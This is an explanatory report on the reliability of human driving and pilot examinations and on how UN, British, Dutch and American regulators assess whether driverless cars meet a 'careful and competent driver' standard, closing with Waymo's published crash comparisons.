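Baughan and Sexton think differences between examiners explain little of the variation in test results. When two examiners sat in the same car for check tests, they agreed very closely on the result. The paper gives no figure for this, and two examiners with the same training could make the same mistakes. Still, their agreement suggests that the learners' driving changed more than the marking did.

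A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a learner makes an average of *m* serious errors per test, at random. The chance of making none, and so passing, is *p* = e⁻ᵐ, and the chance that two tests give the same result is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A learner who averages one serious error passes 37 per cent of the time, and two tests agree only 53 per cent of the time, even with perfect examiners. Agreement rises to 83 per cent at an average of 0.1 errors and 96 per cent at four. The test separates good drivers from bad ones fairly well, but its result is close to chance for those in between, who include the many learners who book a test as soon as they could pass on a good day.

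In *The reliability of driver performance*, Jones found only modest agreement between novices' results when they repeated a University of Southern California driving test after two weeks. Agreement was extremely high when drivers repeated the test after half an hour under tightly controlled conditions.

Baughan and Sexton argue that an unreliable test can still make roads safer. Most people who fail practise more and try again, so the main effect of the test is to make learners practise before they drive alone. For this to work, the test only has to reliably fail people who take it much too early. This argument is weaker when a single pass puts a thousand identical autonomous cars on the road.

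### Do test marks predict crashes?

Baughan and Sexton matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with their answers to a postal questionnaire about their first six months on the road. For men, the number of driving faults in the test was unrelated to the number of accidents they reported. For women, the relation was weak.

The drivers with many faults also tended to drive fewer miles, go out less at night and be slightly older. The researchers allowed for this with a model of the form

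accidents = miles^*b*₁ × exp(*b*₂/age + *b*₃ × night driving + *b*₄ × faults)

In this model, drivers with more faults had more accidents than drivers of the same age who drove the same distance and were equally likely to drive in the dark. The examiners' marks therefore seem to contain some information about safety, which the drivers' own caution hides. But everyone in the sample had passed, so nobody had a serious fault or more than 15 driving faults, and the study can't show how often the people who failed would have crashed.

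*Equality in the driving test*, a later report from the Transport Research Laboratory, gives a clearer warning about validity. It notes that men pass the practical test more often than women but are more likely to be in injury collisions once they start driving. This may be partly because an examiner sees how well people can drive under observation, while many crashes depend on how they choose to drive afterwards.

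### Checklists against overall judgement

An examiner can mark a performance with a checklist or a *global rating*, a single overall judgement that is sometimes split under a few broad headings. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* describes a checklist as a list, written for each task, of directly observable actions marked as done or omitted. Checklists look more objective than global ratings. Medical educators have compared the two methods in the OSCE (objective structured clinical examination), in which candidates move through short stations and do a different task at each.

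In 1996, 53 surgeons in training took an examination consisting of eight 15-minute operations on models. At each station, one qualified surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while another gave only a global rating. Regehr et al. reported in 1998 how consistently each method ranked the trainees from station to station, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Checklists scored 0.79, global ratings after a checklist 0.89, and global ratings alone 0.85. Global ratings also corresponded better than checklists to the trainees' level of training and to independent assessments of the finished operations. Filling in a checklist first did not make the global ratings more reliable or valid.

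In a study Hodges and colleagues published in 1999, medical students, doctors training in family practice and experienced family doctors interviewed actors playing psychiatric patients. Examiners gave the experienced doctors the best global ratings, but those doctors scored worse on the checklists than the students and trainees.

A likely explanation is that the checklist rewarded thoroughness. Suppose a list has 20 questions about a patient's headaches. A student who doesn't know which ones matter asks all 20 and gets full marks. An experienced doctor who recognises migraine after six questions and starts discussing treatment scores 30 per cent. The problem may be worse in psychiatry, where a good interviewer follows up on what the patient says. For a later study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) videotaped 42 clerks, trainees and family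 doctors to find out how experts interview differently.

Driving examiners also have to make judgements that a checklist can't capture. DVSA's *Explaining more about the top 10 driving test faults* (2024) says that a driver leaving a mini roundabout may be too busy controlling the car to check the mirrors or signal, and that the examiner will allow for this. A checklist for leaving a roundabout would include both actions.

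Later research is more favorable to checklists. Wood and Pugh objected in 2019 that the case against checklists rested mainly on the two psychiatry stations of the Hodges study. They compared checklists with ratings at 27 stations in examinations for doctors training in internal medicine. Ratings and checklist scores rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings alone rose at only one.

A systematic review of 45 studies, published in 2015, compared the two methods in simulated medical tasks. Its averages were:

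| Consistency between | Global ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners marking the same performance | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Items on the same form | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well using either method, and global ratings were more consistent across stations. That consistency could reflect a general skill that checklists miss, or a halo effect, in which a confident manner earns high marks at every station. The item figure for checklists comes from only four studies and is very uncertain.

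A well-designed form and well-trained examiners may matter more than the choice between a checklist and a global rating. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found the checklist to be the least reliable of three methods, and its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the global ratings. But *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* found agreement between examiners above 0.9 with both methods in simulated children's emergencies. Checklist writers can also choose better items. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier findings that scores carry over better to other cases when the items help decide between competing diagnoses.

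### Pilot check rides

A pilot's practical test, or check ride, combines measurement with judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the standards and made them part of its regulations through *Airman Certification Standards and Practical Test Standards for Airmen* (2024). The FAA's *Private Pilot for Airplane Category Airman Certification Standards* (2023) requires each applicant to have knowledge, the ability to manage risks, and skill.

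The skill part often has numerical limits. In a steep turn, the pilot banks the aircraft at 45 degrees and flies a full circle. The *PPL Maneuvers Guide* from Student Pilot Resource, an unofficial training site, lists the permitted errors as 5 degrees of bank, 100 feet of altitude, 10 knots of airspeed and 10 degrees of heading when coming out of the turn. The examiner can read all four from the instruments.

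Pilot examiners have no set tolerances for risk management, so they create situations that call for a decision. They may set up a poor approach to the runway or announce an imaginary obstacle, then watch whether the pilot abandons the landing. This works well because the right answer is clear. It is harder to grade a pilot who lands safely after choosing to fly in doubtful weather.

Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues measured how well examiners at a major airline agreed (*As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*). Twenty-eight examiners watched the same 25-minute video of a crew in a simulated flight that included an engine failure, an abandoned landing and low fuel. They marked whether the crew had done each of 29 required actions. The people who had written the marking sheet supplied the correct answers.

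On average the examiners marked 79.6 per cent of the actions correctly, with individual scores from 52 to 97 per cent. The crew had done 23 of the 29 actions, so an examiner who ticked every box without watching would have scored almost the same, 79.3 per cent. The average correlation between two examiners' marks was only 0.38. The examiners gave the crew credit for 32 per cent of the actions it had omitted, possibly because they were used to writing something down only when a crew fell below standard.

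The examiners also gave each of the three parts of the flight an overall rating from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 4 (above average). The ratings for two of the parts covered the whole range, and experience made no measurable difference.

The airline had just introduced the marking sheet, and some examiners misread the items or found the change of scale confusing, so these results probably understate how well examiners could agree. But each examiner's overall ratings broadly matched their own ticks, so Goldsmith and colleagues suggest that many of the disagreements were real differences of opinion about how well the crew had flown.

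Examiners may have good reasons for giving different marks. In *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots used a standard form and gave considerably different marks. Researchers then asked 18 pilots to explain their marks aloud in pairs, and found good reasons for the differences. *Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?* reports that airline captains reached different marks for similar reasons. They also reached the same mark for different reasons, so two examiners who agree on a pass may disagree about what was good in the performance.

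### Making judgement more dependable

Training gives examiners a shared set of examples, and supervision helps keep their standards consistent. DSA watched each examiner conduct at least six tests a year and used a chi-squared test to find any whose results differed from the norm at their test centre. Suppose a centre passes 45 per cent of candidates and one examiner passes 55 out of 100. The chi-squared value is 10²/45 + 10²/55 = 4.04, just over the usual threshold of 3.84. That examiner would deserve a closer look, though the difference could still come from chance or from better candidates. The comparison would also miss the problem if every examiner at the centre became too lenient together.

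*Anchored scales* describe in words what each mark means, as DVSA's tables of faults do. They help when examiners would otherwise give the same mark for different standards of performance. They help less where the descriptions overlap, as they do for hesitation, and rewriting the descriptions can only partly fix this if part of the skill is tacit.

Using several examiners reduces the effect of one person's quirks. If two examiners' marks have a correlation of *r* and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average of *k* examiners is

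*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With the airline's figure of 0.38, four examiners together would reach 0.71. A majority vote of all 28 would have been right on 26 of the 29 actions, far better than the average examiner. On the other three, most examiners made the same mistake. For example, 64 per cent of the examiners said the crew had used the autopilot and related systems to reduce its workload during the abandoned landing, when it had not. More examiners from the same airline would probably have repeated that error.

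Extra examiners also can't make up for a narrow test. *Validation of educational assessments* warns that in the health professions, performance on one task does not predict performance on another. This is the main argument for using many short stations, so that one lucky or unlucky task has less effect on the result. But short stations give examiners little chance to see skills that show only over time, such as a pilot's ability to notice early that fuel will run low.

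Another safeguard is a list of critical errors, any one of which fails the candidate. Without it, a learner could make up for driving through a red light with excellent parking. But the list also lets a single rare event decide the result, which is why so many borderline learners got different results on different days. Basing the result on smaller, more frequent errors should make it more consistent. Britain moved this way in May 1999 when it added the limit of 15 driving faults, though its reason was evidence that minor errors help identify drivers who are more likely to crash. The limit was so high that less than 0.5 per cent of candidates failed because of it.

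Examiners who have to write down their reasons must connect the verdict to something that happened. After a failed test, DVSA examiners describe any serious or dangerous fault in plain words, in case the candidate complains. Someone reviewing the record can spot a fault that was graded wrongly or a reason that doesn't support a fail. But the reviewer can't check what the examiner saw, such as the length of a gap in traffic at a junction, and an examiner can write a convincing reason for a mistaken impression. DVSA treats the examiner's decision as final, so a learner who disputes it gets an explanation, but the result doesn't change.

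## How do regulators decide that a driverless car drives carefully and competently?

British driving examiners compare learners with a safe and competent driver, and regulators now compare driverless cars with a similar hypothetical driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to "careful and competent" human drivers, and the UN's new regulations refer to a "competent and careful" human driver. Neither defines this standard numerically. The manufacturer gathers evidence that its car meets the standard, and officials decide whether the evidence convinces them.

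### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving, which share technical requirements but fall under different treaties. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation 185 is for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds those that apply it, and they accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group, including the United States, China and Canada, whose members each decide whether to write it into national law.

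Twelve parties voted for the template, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will come into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

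Both regulations cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operating domain, including those that hand control to a person at the domain's edge. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, quotes more specific clauses from the draft. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and it must obey the traffic rules wherever it operates. After a collision, it must not move unless a "road safety agent" directs it to.

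Most of the rest concerns how the maker proves all this. A company that wants approval for a robotaxi in one city, for example, first needs a *safety management system*, a process for finding and controlling dangers from design through to service. If a test car once braked late for a cyclist, an auditor might ask who heard about it, who chose the remedy and who checked that it worked.

The company must also show that its test methods are credible. It may use simulation, test tracks and public roads, but it must justify what it infers from each. Some of the draft's rules on simulation cover the qualifications of the individual staff who run the tools, which the Alliance considers far too prescriptive.

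The evidence then goes into a safety case. The authority reviews the argument and audits the company's list of scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. If the company tested the taxi's response to pedestrians only on dry roads, an assessor can refuse to accept that the taxi would yield to them in the rain.

How much testing the authority should do itself is less settled. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission listed tests of whether a safety case is suitable as needing more work.

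After approval, the company must monitor its cars and report serious events. The draft counted an injury as serious if it needed "medical attention" and damage as serious if the car needed a tow. Such events are easy to define, but the Alliance objects that the first threshold could include somebody who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage, and the second could include a car immobilised by a slightly damaged sensor.

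Near misses would give earlier warning but are harder to recognise automatically. The Commission presented research on a large American collection of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. But crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If an indicator wrongly flagged 1 per cent of normal trips, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 trips, perhaps to find one real crash or near miss.

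### Why the UN set so few pass marks

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line" measure of performance.

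This is largely because the regulations differ in scope. UN Regulation 157 can give a formula for cut-ins because it covers one kind of system on roads without pedestrians. The new regulations have to work for a motorway lorry, a city taxi and a slow shuttle, and no single set of numbers would suit all of them. Industry bodies also welcomed the safety-case approach because it allows for innovation.

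The drawback is that two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree. Under Regulation 185, countries accept one another's approvals, so a lenient authority could in effect decide for the rest. The regulation sets competence requirements for authorities. Britain's representative explained in January that these apply only to the authority granting an approval, which makes sense because that authority is the one that examines the evidence.

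A guidance document that went to the forum's November session is meant to make decisions more consistent. Britain proposed the passage on the competent and careful driver in May. The version in UNECE's July text says a maker can take a *reference-driver* approach, comparing its car with a model or a selected group of human drivers, or a *behaviour-based* approach, listing what a competent and careful driver does and showing that the car does it too. Either way, the maker should allow for national differences and take care over which drivers its data describe. The authority therefore has to judge the maker's choice of benchmark as well as the result.

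China's representative said in January that its national rules would build on the UN draft and add "more detailed provisions". China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If a person who should take over doesn't, the system must bring the vehicle to a low-risk state and be able to change lanes on the way. An assessor can test for a lane change much more easily than for a "safe fallback".

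The UN texts are also unfinished. In October Britain listed requirements with no assessment method, and assessments that match no requirement. Japan proposed a study of end-to-end systems, in which one trained network does all the driving, because investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. The Netherlands suggested auditing how companies manage their AI in general, so that authorities would not have to approve each updated model again. This would save a lot of work, but it would let a company change the driving model without any outsider examining the new version. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), called the regulations a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

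### The British self-driving test

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed on 9 September, sets out Britain's plan to use the UN regulation for type approval and then apply its own legal test. A vehicle passes this *self-driving test* if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so "safely and legally" using that feature. The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle passes, and must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Act requires ministers to frame those principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

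The wording came out of a long review by the Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. They considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

These standards can lead to different judgments of the same crash. Suppose another driver cuts in too closely, and the automated car has room to brake but hits them anyway. The car might meet the no-fault standard, because the other driver caused the danger. It fails the careful-driver standard, because a careful driver would have braked. Under the average-driver standard, good driving elsewhere in the car's long record can make up for the crash. The no-fault standard is stricter than the careful-driver standard in another way, since even careful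 people occasionally cause an accident.

Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. According to the chapter headings of the Scottish Law Commission's report, some thought all three standards were too low. The Commissions left the choice of standard to ministers. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

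The Department argues that a careful and competent driver is better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 are attentive and have one crash per million miles, while the other ten have 11 crashes per million miles. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two crashes per million miles. A car that matched this average would crash twice as often as the attentive drivers.

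The Act would allow a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the draft sets the standard as "equivalent" to it. The Department gives two main reasons. The first is that nobody has defined the higher standard, and the behaviours respondents associated with it were mostly ones they also expected from a careful and competent driver. The second is that a stricter British rule would add to the UN's requirements and delay cars that might save lives. This second reason holds only if the cars that arrive sooner are safer than the drivers they replace.

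### Ten principles and no number

The June draft contains ten principles. Each describes how a vehicle should behave, and nearly all leave an important term for somebody to interpret.

| Principle | Wording that needs judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Little in most cases |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle | "smoothly, safely" |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | "timely and contextually appropriate" |
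| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | "safe margins" |
| 5. Behave predictably | "in a way other road users understand" |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users | "considerate" |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | "responding safely" |
| 9. Operate only within the system's limits | "appropriate strategies" near those limits |
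| 10. Suit the territory where it operates | "sufficiently representative" data |

A fleet that saved many car occupants but hit more cyclists could reduce deaths overall and still breach Principle 6. Under Principle 10, a company that wants to rely on statistics should compare its cars with human drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and who drive in comparable places. Ordinary crash records cover everybody, including drunk drivers, so the company would have to find some way of removing them.

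The Department believes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible, but the weak link between learners' test faults and their later accidents gives it only modest support. A car might behave well in every check an assessor thought to make and still have a fault that no human driver has.

Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department refused because British deployments will be too small at first to produce statistically significant results, and because crash rates vary between types of road. Some police forces have also had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Collision figures would also come too late, since the transport secretary has to authorise a vehicle before it has a record in service.

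The argument about sample size is strongest for deaths. Suppose a pilot has 20 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, a million miles in all. On Kalra and Paddock's American figures, it would need 275 years without a death to show that its death rate was no worse than the human one. For reported crashes, it would need only about 1.6 years without one. A modest fleet could therefore show that it met a target for minor crashes, but a company would first have to put the fleet on the road. The Act provides for this later stage by requiring the transport secretary to assess the whole fleet's safety every year and publish the conclusions.

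### What the public thinks the phrase means

Before drafting its statement of safety principles for driverless cars, the Department for Transport commissioned six workshops, three for drivers and three for non-drivers, with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The Department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants described careful and competent driving almost entirely as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, leaving space, signalling and staying calm. They hardly ever mentioned crash rates.

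Participants listed much more than avoiding collisions. They agreed that a trip without incident was not enough if the driver broke rules on the way. Some urban drivers wanted to add "considerate" to "careful and competent", to cover things like letting people out at junctions. They also thought that a driver could be too careful, or so polite that it confused others, and that a competent driver knows how much care a situation needs. British examiners treat hesitation similarly.

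People disagreed about how high the standard is, and one participant complained that "there are 15 different opinions about what it means". Most drivers thought that most people on the road already meet it, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. Another participant, in Stirling, estimated that half of drivers are careful and competent, while others wanted driverless cars to be better than the top 5 per cent of drivers. Some pointed out that a 17-year-old who has just passed the test may be careful and competent but lacks 30 years' experience of odd situations.

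Participants accepted the phrase more readily after the organisers showed them a graph that placed it above the average driver. The researchers acknowledge that the graph may have produced more support than the words alone would have. They also recommend telling the public that the phrase means the standard of "the very best drivers". The Department promises a lower standard in its consultation. In the invented example above, 90 per cent of drivers are attentive, and most of them are far from the very best. If ministers adopt the researchers' wording without raising the standard, people will expect safer cars than the law requires.

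Participants wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check that cars meet it, and they distrusted information straight from manufacturers. But manufacturers supply most of the evidence under both the UN and British schemes.

### Turning examiners' standards on the car

Driving examiners already have a working idea of competent driving, and two countries are trying to use it. In Britain, DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), whose engineers approve vehicle designs, turned the assessment framework for driving examiners into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. Assessors will use these competencies first for pilot services, and the Department expects them to support full authorisation later. The consultation does not list the competencies or say what counts as a fail.

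Some of the examiners' method should work well for driverless cars, such as asking how far the driving fell short and what danger it caused. An assessor would find it harder to judge whether a car looked before pulling out. A car with cameras on every side is always "looking" in some sense, so the assessor would need its sensor records to tell whether it had detected the approaching traffic.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a more specific definition of the careful and competent driver for automated lane-keeping systems, according to the British consultation. The system should drive as well as an existing driver who qualifies for admission to examiner training at CBR, the body that runs Dutch driving tests. Assessors would compare the system's driving with that driver's under various headings drawn from standards for human drivers.

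The definition grew out of an older plan to give cars a driving licence. A government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen notes that in the Netherlands, RDW has traditionally judged the safety of vehicles and CBR the behaviour of drivers. A self-driving car falls under both. In slides from 2018, RDW described the licence as the last of three stages, in which the legal driver is first a human in the car, then a human at a distance, and finally the system itself. AutoRAI's *CBR denkt na over S-rijbewijs voor autonome auto's* reports that CBR was considering an "S licence" for which the car would be tested. René Claesen of CBR said examiners would test the same thing as now, but with the car as the driver.

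Gerard Doll and Gerben Feddes of RDW later described the plan to the magazine Compact. It has four parts:

1. The software competes with an average human driver in simulation.
2. The car goes to a closed track, where testers check how its hardware and software work together and confirm some of the simulated results.
3. It takes a driving exam on public roads.
4. Once it is in service, the authority watches for unsafe updates and odd behaviour, and can recheck a car or ban it.

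A maker would extend its licence step by step, to more kinds of road.

The plan compared the car with an average driver, whereas the newer definition compares it with someone good enough to train as an examiner. In the time between the two, RDW had to work out what the UN's phrase meant. TNO's *Scenario-based validation of ALKS key step towards automated driving* (2024) describes a joint project in which RDW and the research institute TNO studied how to measure careful and competent driving. In April 2024, RDW's adviser Mark Vroegop was telling engineers that no assessment method existed yet. In *Towards Autonomous Driving* (2024), he wanted a car's behaviour to be recognisable, understandable and predictable to the people around it.

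The Dutch definition is more practical than an adjective because it refers to real drivers. RDW could put ten of them on the same route as the car and compare how they handle the same junctions. But admission to examiner training is mainly evidence of skill, and a skilled driver can still choose to drive carelessly, so the comparison may be a better test of competence than of care.

### How a British pilot service gets permission

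The rest of the British Act is due to come into force in late 2027. Until then, companies can apply to run services without a safety driver under a pilot scheme, described in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Trials with a safety driver fall under a separate code of practice.

British regulations forbid leaving a motor vehicle unattended, and a car with nobody in charge of it would normally break that rule. To take part in the scheme, a company therefore needs a *vehicle special order*, which exempts named vehicles from named rules and attaches conditions. It also needs the government to list the vehicle as capable of safely driving itself, and a further permit if the vehicle carries passengers. Officials consult the local police before granting that permit.

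The company first discusses its plans with the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the government's automated-vehicle unit. It then submits a description of the service, the area, the vehicles and the operating domain. Before accepting the application, officials check that it is complete and may ask for a demonstration of the car's driving. The VCA's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* divides the assessment that follows into checks of the driving system, its cyber security and software updates, and the running of the service.

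For the driving system, assessors audit the company's safety management and review its safety case. They look for an argument that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver and can do the whole driving task lawfully with nobody controlling or monitoring it. They use the UN regulation as a guide and check whether the company's simulations suit their purpose. If the company can't provide the expected evidence, it may offer other evidence and explain why it is equivalent.

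Assessors start with the operator's paperwork, then visit to see whether staff follow it. They might read the plan for a car that stops in a junction, then watch the control room deal with one. Remote staff may advise the car but not drive it, so the operator has to show what the car will do if the connection is slow or drops out.

Once the service starts, the company must send an initial report on the most urgent kinds of event within 24 hours of learning of them, and on other reportable events within 30 days. It also files regular reports at intervals that depend on the service. Reportable events include collisions and traffic offences, so officials will learn of some bad driving that hurt nobody.

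Assessors judge the driving mainly on the safety case. The guidance specifies no standard route and no number of faults that would fail the car. A demonstration can confirm that the car does what the company claims in the situations that come up, and DVSA's examiners are well placed to notice poor driving. It can't confirm claims about rare events, so for those the assessors have to rely on the company's tests and their own view of how well the company carried them out.

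### Tesla's supervised system and the speed limit

Regulators can find it hard to agree on even a simple case, as a dispute over Tesla in Europe shows. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, has approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the Netherlands, but Sweden has objected because the software can exceed the speed limit. Despite its name, the product is a driver-assistance system. Learn Driving Theory emphasises that it needs constant human oversight and that the approval does not change the driver's role.

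People can use the standard of a careful and competent driver to argue for or against letting a driverless car speed to keep up with traffic. When everyone on a road is doing 5 km/h over the limit, other drivers will tailgate and overtake a car that keeps to it, and many experienced drivers would match the traffic. But a careful driver obeys the law, and software that speeds does so in every car that runs it. Measuring the car's speed can't settle this, since both sides agree on what the car does.

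The UN's rules for driver assistance partly avoid the question. Their text, on EUR-Lex, acknowledges that a system may not be able to follow every national traffic rule in its manoeuvres, and relies on the driver to make up for this. The reason given is that traffic rules are complex and differ between countries. That is a reasonable excuse for an obscure rule about priority, but a weak one for a speed limit, which is among the easiest rules for software to follow. The text also warns that the better a system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less they will supervise it.

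A driverless car has no human driver to make up for its shortcomings. The new UN regulations require it to comply with traffic rules, and the first British principle expressly includes speed limits. The Dutch regulator, RDW, approved Tesla's software as part of a system that includes an attentive human, so the approval isn't evidence that the software could meet the standard for driving alone.

### Approval in the United States

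American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so federal standards have to be clear enough for a company to tell whether it complies. The law requires standards to be objective, and the Alliance argues that "competent and careful" doesn't qualify. No federal safety standard specifically for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. A company certifies that its car meets the ordinary vehicle standards, and then deals with the states.

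The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has traditionally regulated the design and performance of vehicles, while states have regulated drivers and how people use vehicles. NHTSA's older guidance keeps this division for automated cars, but it fits them poorly because the driver is now part of the car's design. No federal agency gives these cars a driving test, and Nevada has stopped giving one.

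Federal officials rely more on what happens once the cars are on the road. In March, NHTSA (2026) asked to extend its crash-reporting requirement, in a streamlined form, for three years. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and behavioural competencies, and will take comments until July 2027.

The United States voted for the UN template, but the vote doesn't commit it to adopting the whole text. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds it can't. The AAMVA (2026), which represents state licensing officials, supported the draft's focus on performance. The car industry supported adoption but asked for large changes before any of the text became American law.

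The American system lets companies start sooner and spares officials a judgement they may not be equipped to make. But until something goes wrong, the public has to rely on the company's own opinion of how well its cars drive.

### Is the standard too vague?

The Alliance mainly objects that the UN text doesn't define the human driver with whom the car is compared, or explain how a manufacturer would show that its car is equivalent. It thinks it is too early to put the comparison into law, while researchers are still working out how to measure it. It also rejects an absolute ban on causing collisions, since sensors can be blocked and no car can stop instantly. It adds that American traffic laws vary from state to state and often call for discretion.

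Consumer advocates partly share this view. Wallace of Consumer Reports wants regulators to evaluate automated systems as drivers, but told NHTSA that comparing them with human drivers requires "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria", according to Collision Repair Mag. Both industry and consumer groups want such criteria, industry so that companies know when they have done enough and consumer groups to prevent companies from deciding that themselves.

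Nobody has good numbers for measuring careful and competent driving. The Alliance suggests replacing the ban on causing collisions with a requirement to avoid "unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure than careful driving. The modelled drivers in Regulation 157 were an attempt at precision, but they differ from each other and from real people. A number fixed now could also outlast the technology it was written for, or become a target that manufacturers tune their cars to hit. These are good reasons to wait before setting a single pass mark for all driving, but weaker reasons to have no numbers at all, because regulators can already set limits for particular things, such as following distances, and leave the rest to judgement.

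Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, propose judging each harmful act by an automated car as a court would judge a person's driving. If the car hits a cyclist, and a reasonable driver, attentive and sober, would have avoided the collision in the same circumstances, the company would be liable, however good the rest of its record.

This addresses a weakness of averages. Suppose a fleet has half as many crashes per mile as human drivers, but one of its cars drives through a clearly marked road closure and injures a worker. The fleet's statistics would still look excellent. A court would not excuse a human driver who did this just because they had driven carefully for 20 years, and under the proposal it would not excuse the company for its fleet's good record either. Courts also have long experience deciding what is "reasonable" in situations that no rule covered.

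Under the proposal, two juries can disagree about what a reasonable driver would have done, and they have to reconstruct the event from records that the company may hold. A human standard is also too low where the car can do better than a human. If the car's radar detected a child behind a parked van and the car failed to slow down, a court that considered only what a human could have seen might not hold the company liable.

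Above all, a court judges only after somebody has been hurt, so the proposal can't help an authority decide whether to let the first cars onto the road. It could, however, work alongside an authorisation system. The British Department expects its principles to help the transport secretary judge individual collisions after authorisation and decide on penalties. A car authorised on the strength of a persuasive safety case would then have to meet the same standard again each time it hit someone.

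## What has the record of driverless cars in service shown?

American companies can put driverless cars on the road without a government driving test, so their crash records are the main public evidence of how well the cars drive. Only Waymo's record is both long and open to outside checking. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The distance is still too short to support claims about deaths, and crash figures miss some kinds of bad driving, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

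### How Waymo compares with human drivers

An early comparison by Waymo's researchers covered 7.1 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's rate was 80 per cent below the human benchmark for crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent below it for police-reported crashes. The same team extended the work in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction, 96 per cent, was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 85 per cent less frequent, but the researchers had very few to count.

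Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a different measure, the claims that other people make against a driver's liability insurance. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers, reductions of 88 and 92 per cent. Compared with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent, so old cars in the benchmark explain little of the difference. Claims have the advantage of being recorded whether or not anyone called the police. But people mostly claim against a driver they think was to blame, so the study provides little information about crashes that other drivers caused.

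The newest figures cover almost five times the distance that the 2025 paper did. The counts in this table are calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes, and from the difference it reports between its crashes and those expected of human drivers.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
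| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 per cent rarer, and those involving cyclists 86 per cent rarer. The improvement was smallest where one vehicle ran into the back of another. Waymo had 88 injury crashes of this kind against an expected 169, and they made up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

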